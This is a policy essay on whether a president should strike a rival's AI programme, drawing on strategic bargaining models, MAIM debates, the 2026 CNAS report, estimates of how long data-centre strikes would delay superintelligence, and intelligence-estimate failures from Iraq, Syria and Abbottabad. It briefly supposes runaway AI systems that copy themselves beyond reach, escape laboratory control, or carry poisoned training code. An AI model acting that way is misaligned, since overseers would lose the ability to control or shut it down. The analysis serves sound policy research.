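If a state can see its rival start the programme, there is no war. The state threatens to attack, and the rival doesn't start because it believes the threat. Attacking would clearly be better for the state than letting the weapon appear.

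If the programme is hard to detect, the rival may hope to finish the weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is built. Its opponent can't tell whether the rival is hiding a programme or doesn't have one. If the opponent never attacks on suspicion, the rival has a strong reason to arm. If it always attacks, the rival gains nothing by arming, and the attacks hit a country with no weapons programme. Neither policy is stable, so each side has to be unpredictable. As a result, some secret programmes succeed, and some attacks hit states that were not arming.

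In Debs and Monteiro's model, more effective preventive attacks are, surprisingly, more likely to hit a state that isn't arming. The strike rule helps to explain why. With the earlier numbers, a government becomes willing to strike when p reaches 40 per cent, so a strike at that threshold is a mistake six times in ten. If better weapons raise s from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold falls to 22 per cent, and a strike there is a mistake nearly eight times in ten. Debs and Monteiro's main historical case was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

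An AI programme is closer to the hidden case than the visible one, because satellites can't show what a data centre is training. The model therefore gives a president a reason to be wary of a proposal that improves the strike plan but not the intelligence.

### Fear of the other side's fear

Even two governments that want peace can frighten each other into war. Schelling (1958) gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot for fear that the burglar will, and the burglar, realising this, has more reason to shoot first. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* examined whether a small initial fear could grow this way between two rational players who both understood their predicament.

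Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND and later famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, worked out how much fear it would take. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined the "critical risk" as the probability of an enemy attack at which a government would be indifferent between waiting and striking first:

critical risk = (peace − striking first) / (peace − being struck first)

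Each term is the value a government places on that outcome. Let peace be worth 0, striking first −20 and being struck first −100. The critical risk is then 20 per cent. Suppose each side starts by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack. One side then learns that the other has had a false alarm, and judges that there is a 15 per cent chance the alarm has scared the other into attacking. Its estimate of the chance of an attack rises to 23.5 per cent, above its critical risk. It strikes, although neither side wanted a war and there was no plot.

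Ellsberg's main example was a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. They would have added to the damage the United States could do in a surprise attack, but the Soviet Union could easily have destroyed them by attacking first. Both sides would have had more reason to go first, and each would have known that about the other. A powerful cyber-attack AI that runs in a few exposed data centres would have the same fault. Ellsberg preferred weapons such as missile submarines, which could survive an attack without making a first strike much more attractive. The nearest equivalent for AI may be to protect the things an AI would attack, for example by keeping nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks.

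Ellsberg made only modest claims for this kind of arithmetic, calling his framework "a machine for asking useful questions". The strike rule is likewise most useful for showing which of its numbers two advisers disagree about.

### MAIM and its critics

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They modelled MAIM on the nuclear stand-off, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. If a state tried to use AI to dominate the world, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. They think such sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position. They want governments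 to make MAIM more stable because it would force everyone to develop superintelligence slowly and with the others' consent.

In Debs and Monteiro's terms, Hendrycks and his co-authors assume that rivals can see a dangerous project in time and have a credible way to stop it. Critics have questioned both assumptions.

Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims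 hold.

The remaining 75 per cent matters more to a president. Delaney's figures give a 30 per cent chance that China never sees the danger in those terms and a 28 per cent chance that it sees the danger but doesn't act effectively. That leaves about 17 per cent for the worst case, in which China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Successful deterrence is therefore only about one and a half times as likely as a confrontation between nuclear powers. Delaney's probabilities are personal judgements, and they aren't independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response.

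A persistent objection is that nobody knows exactly which AI projects would justify sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't define them precisely. Hendrycks later gave the example of thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. But laboratories automate their research gradually, and Delaney points out that a country could keep adding a little computing power so that no single step seemed worth a war. He also gives the opposing argument that Russia is more careful because it doesn't know exactly what a jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down.

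In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that a rival would need to attack, because China could probably catch up by stealing an American model, and a country with well-protected nuclear weapons could still retaliate against an opponent with better AI. If so, D is much smaller than MAIM assumes.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that trying to escape this problem by winning the race to superintelligence would be self-defeating for the United States. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over nuclear-armed opponents. If that is true, and China and Russia understand it, they have the same reason for attacking an American project as the United States would have for attacking theirs. A state could race without this danger only if its rivals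 didn't realise what was at stake, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals believed they could win. Katzke and Futerman think a project this large would probably be impossible to hide.

They add that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it. Even a controlled system would give a few people enormous power at home.

Their remedy depends on what kind of game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and agreements collapse. Katzke and Futerman think the countries face a trust dilemma, in which both most want joint restraint and each races only because it fears the other will. For example, suppose a country values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 1. It does better to hold back if it thinks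 the chance that the other is racing is below 50 per cent. Inspections that lowered this suspicion could stop the race without changing what either country wanted.

This conclusion depends on whether inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI often can't be told apart. The evidence so far favours Vaynman and Volpe, since in 2026 the companies with the strongest unreleased models also sell AI to the public.

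### The Stokes report

*Superpowers and AGI*, which Stokes published on 27 August 2026, is one of the few American policy reports to consider a strike on China's AI programme. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considers what Washington and Beijing might do while both pursue AGI, when one is on the verge of it, when only one has it, and when both do. He warns that these stages could be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe AGI arriving. He also doubts that China is in an all-out race. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the main goal of Chinese developers, as it is in Silicon Valley.

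The report's recommendation is narrower than the headlines about it. CNAS advises the government to run a scenario exercise on when and how it would try to keep China from reaching AGI. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China and better tracking of the computing power and other inputs AGI would need. At an online event the following week, Stokes said agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

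Stokes discusses bombing as one option. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his remark that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and summarises his idea as bombing them "to smithereens". Stokes also wrote that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries had never crossed. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the report as suggesting strikes. Within about a week, coverage had turned a proposal to study a question into a proposal to attack. If Chinese analysts relied on such summaries, they could have overestimated the chance of an American strike, and this kind of overestimate starts Schelling's spiral.

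William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future, and warned that doing so could start a war between two nuclear-armed states. In terms of the strike rule, Hartung thinks p would be too uncertain and r too high. This is a strong argument against ordering a strike but a weaker one against the exercise, which might lead officials to the same conclusion before they had to decide under pressure.

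### What bombs could and could not destroy

Data centres are vulnerable to attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm. But those sites were in the Gulf, and bombing a data centre in America or China would mean bombing the territory of a nuclear power. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centres will be on home soil, where only the most aggressive kind of attack could reach them.

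*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes a model of how long such attacks would delay superintelligence. It starts with forecasts of each country's computing power and of improvements in software, removes part of the computing power, and recalculates when the country would reach superintelligence. Destroying even 90 per cent of a country's existing AI computing power makes little difference to that date, because so much new capacity is on the way. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the big American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion for 2026 alone.

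In the model, the longest delay from attacking chip factories is almost ten times the longest from attacking existing data centres, because most of the chips a rival will need don't exist yet. But by the time there is clear evidence of a dangerous system, its owner has probably installed most of the chips it requires. Attacking both kinds of target keeps the strike effective for longer. The longest delays of all come from destroying new data centres month after month, which amounts to a continuing war.

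The overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no version of the model produced a delay of more than three years. Even that would require hitting several dozen sites, some with several buildings to destroy. The defender could also shift computing power from ordinary customers to its leading laboratory. In the model, giving that laboratory nine-tenths of the surviving computing power almost cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, the laboratory could end up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

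These figures are for a defender that keeps building at full speed. The actual delay could be longer if investors refused to fund new sites that might also be attacked, or if a frightened government agreed to stop. It could be shorter if the defender had prepared hidden sites.

If a successful strike would delay superintelligence by only three years, D is the value of those years rather than of preventing superintelligence for good. If those years are worth 30 on the scale used earlier, with s at 0.5 and C at 20, the strike prevents an expected loss of at most 15. That is less than C, so the strike isn't worthwhile even if the threat is certain. The years might also be less useful than peaceful ones, because the rival would probably move its work into protected military sites and stop cooperating on safety.

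The model covers only computing power. Bombing would miss any copies of the trained AI stored elsewhere. It would also miss the methods used to build the AI, which are in researchers' heads and in documents on many computers. Delaney's list of possible attacks includes killing leading AI researchers, an extreme step that would still leave their published and stored work intact.

A strike against a runaway AI might have no useful target. Suppose the AI has ten copies in different places, the government somehow knows where they all are, and each attack has a 90 per cent chance of success. The chance of destroying every copy is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. With 20 copies, it is about 12 per cent. A single surviving copy could make more. Many of the computers would belong to hospitals, companies and foreign governments that had nothing to do with the attack, so C would rise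 as s fell.

Timing makes the decision harder because an early strike has fewer targets to hit and does more damage to future production, but the evidence is weakest then. As p rises, s tends to fall. The American officials who debated attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 at least had only a few large, fixed sites to consider.

### Sabotage, theft, shutdown and talks

Covert sabotage has a smaller downside than bombing, so it can be worthwhile on weaker evidence. If a cyberattack on a training run has a 30 per cent chance of averting a loss of 100 and itself causes a loss of 3, the threshold is only 10 per cent, and a single warning at 14 per cent would be enough. But a government that acts on such weak evidence will often sabotage harmless projects, and if the victim finds out, the true loss may be far above 3. Wilkins reports that Stokes thought cyberattacks on AGI might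 not provoke large-scale retaliation. That may hold for one attack on one laboratory, but it is less certain during a crisis, when the victim may take the intrusion for the start of a war.

Cyberattacks also become less effective with repeated use, because the defender can repair a previously unknown software flaw once an attacker has used it. After a few attacks, laboratories would probably disconnect their most important systems from the internet and screen their staff more carefully. A subtler method is to damage the rival's trust in its own system. Delaney suggests that China could make the Pentagon reluctant to use an American system by hiding malicious code in its training run, or merely claiming to have done so.

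Unlike sabotage or bombing, theft gives a government a copy of the AI that it can test to learn what it can do. Theft also narrows the gap between the two sides, which reduces the shift in power that causes the commitment problem. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. But Stokes notes that American intelligence agencies haven't been organised to collect technological secrets for decades, so a president couldn't improvise this in a week. A government that stole a model would also need enough computing power to run it, and might lose control of it.

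A shutdown makes most sense if the AI is running in the United States or has no known owner. The president can ask American companies to stop a model, and network operators can disconnect infected systems, without first deciding whether China, a criminal group or nobody is responsible. A shutdown mainly disrupts the country's own hospitals, banks and businesses. Officials can reverse most of that disruption if the alarm proves false, whereas they can't undo a missile strike. But a domestic shutdown doesn't affect a rival's data centre abroad.

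The government could also prepare to live through a rival's breakthrough. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes this approach for the transition to AGI. Protection reduces the loss from a rival's success and so weakens the reason to strike, but it has to be in place before the warning arrives.

Talks can start within hours if there is someone to call. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The leaders were due to discuss AI again in Washington in September. Before that meeting, Stokes said the best realistic result was for both sides to find the talks constructive.

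Even a modest channel could be useful in the first days. If an unknown AI is attacking networks in both countries, each government can tell the other that it is under attack too and share technical evidence of it. That would reduce fear on both sides, and therefore the chance that either strikes first. Reassurance is harder when a rival is close to superintelligence, because the commitment problem makes its assurances worth little without verification. Some researchers want governments to prepare arrangements for this in advance. The historian Niall Ferguson argued for détente through AI arms control in a Hoover Institution (2026) working paper, and the collection by Kreps and colleagues includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would help separate military from civilian uses.

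Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack American data centres would probably also accept limits on its own. If he is right, China may be most willing to bargain when a strike looks most tempting. A president would have to offer a deal before bombing, because a government that has just lost its data centres has less to trade and much less reason to trust the terms.

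## How intelligence judgements are worded and understood

The strike rule depends on the probability that the threat is real, but a president seldom gets that as a single number. Intelligence analysts express how likely something is in words or numbers, which are called estimative probability. They usually use words, such as "likely" or "we assess with moderate confidence", and readers often misinterpret them.

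An intelligence analyst reads raw reports, such as an intercept or a satellite image, and writes a judgement about what they mean. Other agencies comment, and the wording changes until they accept it or record a dissent. The most formal result is a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the shared view of all the US intelligence agencies and normally takes weeks or months. In the first days of an AI crisis, the president would depend more on the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles delivered each morning, and on what the intelligence chiefs said in person. Anyone who edits or passes on a judgement can drop a qualification to save time.

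### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 American analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the board had in mind. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, although they had all worked on the sentence and approved it.

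Kent drew up a chart to fix the meanings. "Almost certain" stood for 93 per cent, give or take about 6, and "probable" for 75 per cent, give or take about 12. He wanted to keep an unmodified "possible" for important things whose odds nobody could estimate. The colleagues he called "poets" objected that this gave language a bogus precision. Kent admitted they had one good argument, that many readers are poets too and won't notice the exact meaning. A later CIA survey by Wark, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

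US intelligence agencies now have an official scale on which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent, but the scale helps only if the president knows it.

Kent also separated statements of fact from two kinds of judgement. An analyst who says a photograph shows an airfield is stating a fact. Saying that the airfield is military is a judgement about something knowable. Saying that its owners will lengthen the runway is a judgement about something that may be unknowable, because they may not have decided. A briefing on a rival's AI would mix all three kinds of statement. The briefer might say that a data centre exists, that it is probably training a new model, and that the rival's leader may use the model against the United States. The last statement can sound as certain as the first if the briefer delivers all three in the same tone.

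### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable analysts think something is. Confidence, in official use, describes how good their information is, so one can change without the other. Former CIA director Michael Hayden recalled in Bangor Daily News' *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (2011) that in 2007 analysts planned to repeat their judgement that Iran was determined to get a nuclear weapon, but to lower their confidence from high to medium. They had no evidence against the judgement, but their supporting evidence was getting old.

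"Low confidence" is ambiguous even to specialists. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) divides confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information might change the estimate. In the paper's experiments, national security professionals judged risky decisions differently depending on which of the three they read about.

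How much an estimate could change matters most to a president who is deciding whether to wait. Suppose analysts give a 50 per cent chance that a rival has finished training a dangerous model. If a well-placed agent will report tomorrow, the figure may soon be 5 or 95. If no source is likely to learn more for months, it will stay near 50. Under an official directive, analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them, but a briefer answering questions aloud can easily combine the two.

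### Iraq, 2002: missing evidence becomes a judgement

An earlier mistake in the opposite direction influenced the Iraq estimate. In November 1990 US analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they discovered a large programme that was much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected, and they did not want to be fooled again.

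In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They also judged that it had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no such stockpiles and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme. President Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to investigate. The commission concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies had been "dead wrong". It blamed poor collection, bad analysis and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis was assumption.

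The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, a chapter of the same report, describes how the assumption became harder to overturn. Analysts initially inferred from Iraq's record of using chemical weapons and deceiving inspectors that it was probably still hiding something. The commission thought this reasonable, but over time the analysts came to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and they explained the lack of evidence by Iraq's skill at concealment.

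The main evidence for a nuclear programme was Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies believed they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Yet the tubes matched the size and material of those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story and counted it in favour of their theory. But Iraq would have said the same whether it was lying or not, so by the logic of the Bayes example its answer should have barely changed the probability.

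The agencies labelled their nuclear judgement "moderate confidence", but readers could not tell from the label how heavily the judgement depended on the tubes. Bush's daily briefings made this worse, because their headlines left no room for doubt and repeated articles from one source looked like confirmation. Serious doubts about the defector Curveball emerged after the estimate came out, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about them before he presented the case to the UN.

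The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but it had no mandate to investigate how politicians used those judgements in public. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, argues in Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian reactor* that the Bush administration exaggerated and distorted them.

Analysts could easily reason the same way about AI. If a Chinese laboratory stopped publishing research, an analyst who already believed in a secret superintelligence project would take the silence as a sign of it. If the laboratory released a mediocre model, the analyst could call it a decoy. The president could usefully ask analysts what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

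### Syria, 2007: a reactor without a weapons programme

Five years later the agencies had better evidence and were much more cautious. They had seen contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and Syrian officials for years, and had noticed a large building in the Syrian desert whose purpose they couldn't identify. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) reports that in March 2007 Israeli agents broke into the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission and copied about three dozen photographs from his computer. The photographs, taken inside the building, showed a nuclear reactor under construction.

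Israel showed the pictures to Washington in April. Bush told his intelligence chiefs, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure." Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs with those in satellite images. Hayden gave the material to two separate groups, as Zenko describes in *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*. A private expert, who did not know where the building was, identified it within days as a North Korean reactor. A team of CIA analysts was ordered to prove that it was something else, and the best alternative they could find was a fake reactor.

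Hayden told Bush he had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade. He had medium confidence that North Korea had helped build the reactor, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme.

Despite the last of these, Hayden told Bush that there was a weapons programme, and that the CIA could think of no other use for the building, which was not set up to produce electricity. In the terms used above, the likelihood was high, but confidence was low because analysts had found no plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel and no work on a warhead. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), an intelligence official told reporters, "We believe it, but it's low based on the physical evidence." One reporter kept returning to the point, apparently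 unable to see how officials could believe something and have low confidence in it.

Bush's advisers agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what to do. At a meeting on 17 June, only Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to bomb the reactor, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Assad has no atomic bomb thank Israel*, which draws on a book by Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice feared a wider war involving Syria and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said, half joking, that every administration got one preemptive war against a Muslim country and this one had already had one. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011) recall in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* that some lower-ranking officials thought Israel should act.

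Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to attack. Bush replied that he could not justify it "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". On 12 July Bush decided instead to send Syria an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under international supervision. Olmert feared that Syria would stall until the reactor was running, when bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates. To explain the missing weapons team, he suggested that it might be hidden inside a secretive Syrian research centre, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's mission to destroy Syria's nuclear reactor*.

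Israel's security cabinet debated for weeks. The defence minister, Ehud Barak, wanted to delay so that the army could prepare for retaliation. On 5 September the cabinet voted to strike, with one abstention, and that night eight aircraft destroyed the reactor. The attack killed at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen. Israel said nothing in public, reasoning that President Bashar al-Assad would not retaliate if he could deny that anything important had happened. Assad issued a denial and did not retaliate.

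It is hard to tell how much the phrase "low confidence" affected Bush's decision. Makovsky writes that after hearing it, Bush no longer felt he had the political cover to strike. Zenko thinks Bush's main concern was the risk of attacking another Muslim country. If so, the phrase gave him a respectable reason for a choice he already preferred. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that Hayden had emphasised the low-confidence judgement to discourage an attack, but Hayden denied it.

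Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear proliferation, asked in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) why anybody was reassured that no plutonium plant had been found, when the agencies might have missed it. His doubt was reasonable. Abrams and his co-authors say that the agencies also had low confidence in the nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea until the photographs arrived. Still, Bush would have had to defend any attack in public, only four years after a war over weapons that didn't exist, so he needed evidence as well as belief. A president with satellite images of a rival's data centre, but no proof of what its AI was for, would be in much the same position.

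### Abbottabad, 2011: too many numbers

In the spring of 2011 President Obama's advisers gave him probabilities as numbers, which he found little help. The CIA believed that Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. At a meeting in March the leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95 per cent. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60. Most people said about 80, and some said 40 or even 30. Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

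Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that he should have arrived at a higher figure. If 40 per cent of the marbles in one urn are red and 80 per cent in another, the chance of drawing a red marble from an urn picked at random is 60 per cent, the average of the two. Estimates can be averaged in the same way. If you think the higher estimate is twice as credible as the lower one, the answer is 67 per cent. Giving equal weight to estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent produces 69 per cent. The lowest estimate came from a team told to argue against the evidence, so it deserved less weight. Leaving it out raises the average to 78 per cent.

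The political scientist Friedman told an interviewer for WUSF (2014) that by putting the odds at 50/50, Obama was in effect giving most weight to the least credible estimates. People also tend to say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. Friedman thought the analysts should have weighted the estimates themselves and given the president one figure, with a separate statement of their confidence.

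Averaging the estimates is right only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Morell said that everyone had, and that their estimates differed because of their past experience. His own low figure reflected his part in the Iraq estimate. If the evidence differs, an average can be badly wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5 per cent estimate that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and goes up to 30 per cent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes up to 40. The average is 35, but if the two clues are independent, Bayes' theorem gives about 84 per cent. In an AI crisis, one agency could similarly hold an intercept that another hasn't seen. The president should therefore ask whether advisers who disagree have seen the same evidence.

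The economist John Kay argues in *The Point Of Probabilities* that by "50/50" Obama meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and wasn't estimating the odds. Obama approved the raid and bin Laden was there, but a single success can't show whether 50% or 69% was the better estimate. The difference would have changed the decision only if Obama's threshold for acting had been between the two.

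Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn that caution can bias an estimate in either direction. Analysts understate the chance of good news, such as having found bin Laden, when they fear disappointment, and overstate the chance of a threat when they fear missing an attack. With a possible superintelligence, they would tend to overstate the threat. If advisers then chose a low threshold for a strike because the stakes were so high, they would be counting the same fear twice, once in the estimate and once in the threshold.

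### Which signs of intent people notice

The Iraq and Syria estimates were largely about what a country had, and the Abbottabad estimate was about where one man was living. Judging what a rival intends to do is harder, and leaders and intelligence agencies judge this differently. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared their approaches in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), using British records on Nazi Germany from the 1930s and American records on the Soviet Union from the Carter and Reagan presidencies.

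Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence agencies inferred intentions mainly from military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count. Leaders paid more attention to vivid personal impressions and to signs that fitted what they already believed. After first meeting Hitler, Neville Chamberlain thought he could rely on his word, and was badly wrong. Reagan grew to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over several summits, and was largely right, while US intelligence was still concentrating on the size of the Soviet arsenal. Neither method is therefore a safe way to judge an adversary's intentions.

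Yarhi-Milo's evidence covers only three periods and two governments, and the rivals' forces were much easier to count than an AI's abilities are to measure. But the pattern suggests how a briefing might go wrong. The agencies would report a jump in computing power and infer hostile plans from it, while the president would remember how Xi Jinping had sounded on the telephone, and each might think the other was ignoring the evidence.

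### Do numbers help?

Numbers reduce the confusion that Kent found. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed volunteers sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which defines "very likely" as a chance above 90 per cent. The volunteers took it to mean considerably less, even with the definitions in front of them, but came closer when the number appeared next to the word. Numbers also preserve information. When Friedman and others rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to the official verbal scale, the forecasts became less accurate.

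*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, by Friedman, Zeckhauser and the psychologist Jennifer Lerner, tested the common fear that numerical estimates make officials overconfident and so more willing to take risks. National security professionals who read numerical estimates were less willing to support risky action than those who read verbal ones, and more willing to gather further information. But when the participants had to make estimates themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the weaker forecasters. These findings support giving presidents numbers and training the people who produce them. However, the participants were answering survey questions about imaginary operations, and nobody has run the experiment on cabinet members who are frightened by a real crisis.

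The objection about false precision is more serious for AI. "62 per cent" sounds like a measurement, when it may be only a guess about something that has never happened. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that a number expresses only the analyst's belief, and that a vague phrase implies a number anyway: someone told only that the chance is between 40 and 80 per cent should act as if it were 60. This holds if the analysts can at least define the possibilities. They leave aside what they call ignorance, where nobody can list all the possible answers. The behaviour of an unknown AI might be such a case. Analysts could still give odds on narrower questions, such as whether the attack will reach a second power grid within 48 hours, and admit that they have none for what the AI will ultimately do.

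### An honest estimate of an unknown AI

"Is the threat real?" combines at least five questions, and analysts giving an honest estimate would answer each one separately. Suppose the agencies believe a rival has built a dangerous system. The figures below are illustrative, and those for capability, control and intent are each conditional on the judgements above them being true.

| Judgement | Likelihood | Confidence |
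|---|---|---|
| Existence: the rival is running a system well beyond any public model | 90% | High: two independent sources |
| Capability: it could disable important American defences | 40% | Low: no American has tested it |
| Control: the rival's government can direct and stop it | 80% | Low: one source inside the laboratory |
| Intent: the government plans to use it against the United States within three months | 15% | Medium: intercepts, but no order |
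| Time left: the rival will move copies beyond reach | 10% within a week, 50% within three months | Low: mostly assumption |

A briefer could accurately tell the president that the system almost certainly exists and that the rival probably controls it. But if there is a 90 per cent chance that the system exists and a 40 per cent chance that it is dangerous if it does, the chance of a dangerous system is 36 per cent. An adviser who wants a preventive strike is relying on that figure. An adviser who calls the strike preemptive is relying on the chance that the rival plans to attack with the system, which is only about 4 per cent. There is also a chance of about 7 per cent that the system is dangerous and the rival does not fully control it, which is a reason to telephone the rival.

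Each line should also state which sources it shares with the others, how much of it is assumption, and what news could change it and when that news might come. If the agencies looked for something and didn't find it, they should say how likely they would have been to find it if it were there. That would have helped with the Iraqi weapons and the Syrian plutonium plant.

After an attack of unknown origin, the first question is whether an AI is responsible at all. The damage shows the minimum capability of whoever or whatever caused it. To judge who or what was in control, analysts would have to divide 100 per cent probability between a hostile state, criminals, a laboratory's escaped test, a runaway AI and an explanation nobody has thought of. On the first day, the share for that unknown explanation should probably be large.

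## What military advisers recommend

After hearing how likely the threat is, the president needs to know what the armed forces could do about it. In the strike rule, the intelligence chiefs provide p, the probability that the threat is real. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs provides much of s, the chance that a strike works, and part of C, its cost. Evidence from American crises mostly suggests that generals advise against starting a war, contrary to what many people assume, but it doesn't show the same caution about how hard to fight one.

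### Starting a war and enlarging one

In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crisis*, Betts (1991) compared the advice of senior officers and civilian officials in American crises that included Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. He studied 20 decisions about whether to intervene and ten about whether to escalate. The officers were generally no keener to intervene than the civilians, but once the fighting had started, they tended to want more force and to want it sooner. Betts also found that officers had the most influence when they advised against using force. A president could easily ignore a general who was eager to fight, but going to war over the generals' objections was politically dangerous.

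That danger may have grown. Krebs and Ralston (2021) report in *More Deferential but Also More Political* that 43 per cent of Americans in 2021 wanted civilians to have the final say on using force, down from 53 per cent in 1998–99.

David Petraeus, who later commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, studied the cases after 1973 in *Military Influence And the Post-Vietnam Use of Force* (1989). He concluded that military leaders had been neither the most warlike advisers nor the most influential, though he did not think they were doves. Petraeus was a serving army officer writing about his own profession, but his conclusion agrees with Betts's.

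Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, compared countries instead of advisers and reached a very different conclusion. He found that states under military government were significantly more likely to start militarised conflicts than states under civilian control. In his view, American officers may be cautious because civilians can punish them for a failed military action, and officers without that supervision may be less cautious.

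Sechser's result may instead arise because countries with dangerous neighbours are more likely both to end up under military rule and to get into fights. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, found that the link between military rule and starting conflicts disappeared once he accounted for threats to a state's territory. *Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force* (2026) still describes the cross-national findings as mixed. Because the Chairman advises the US president and does not govern, the dispute matters less for US decisions than for guessing what a rival with politically powerful generals would do.

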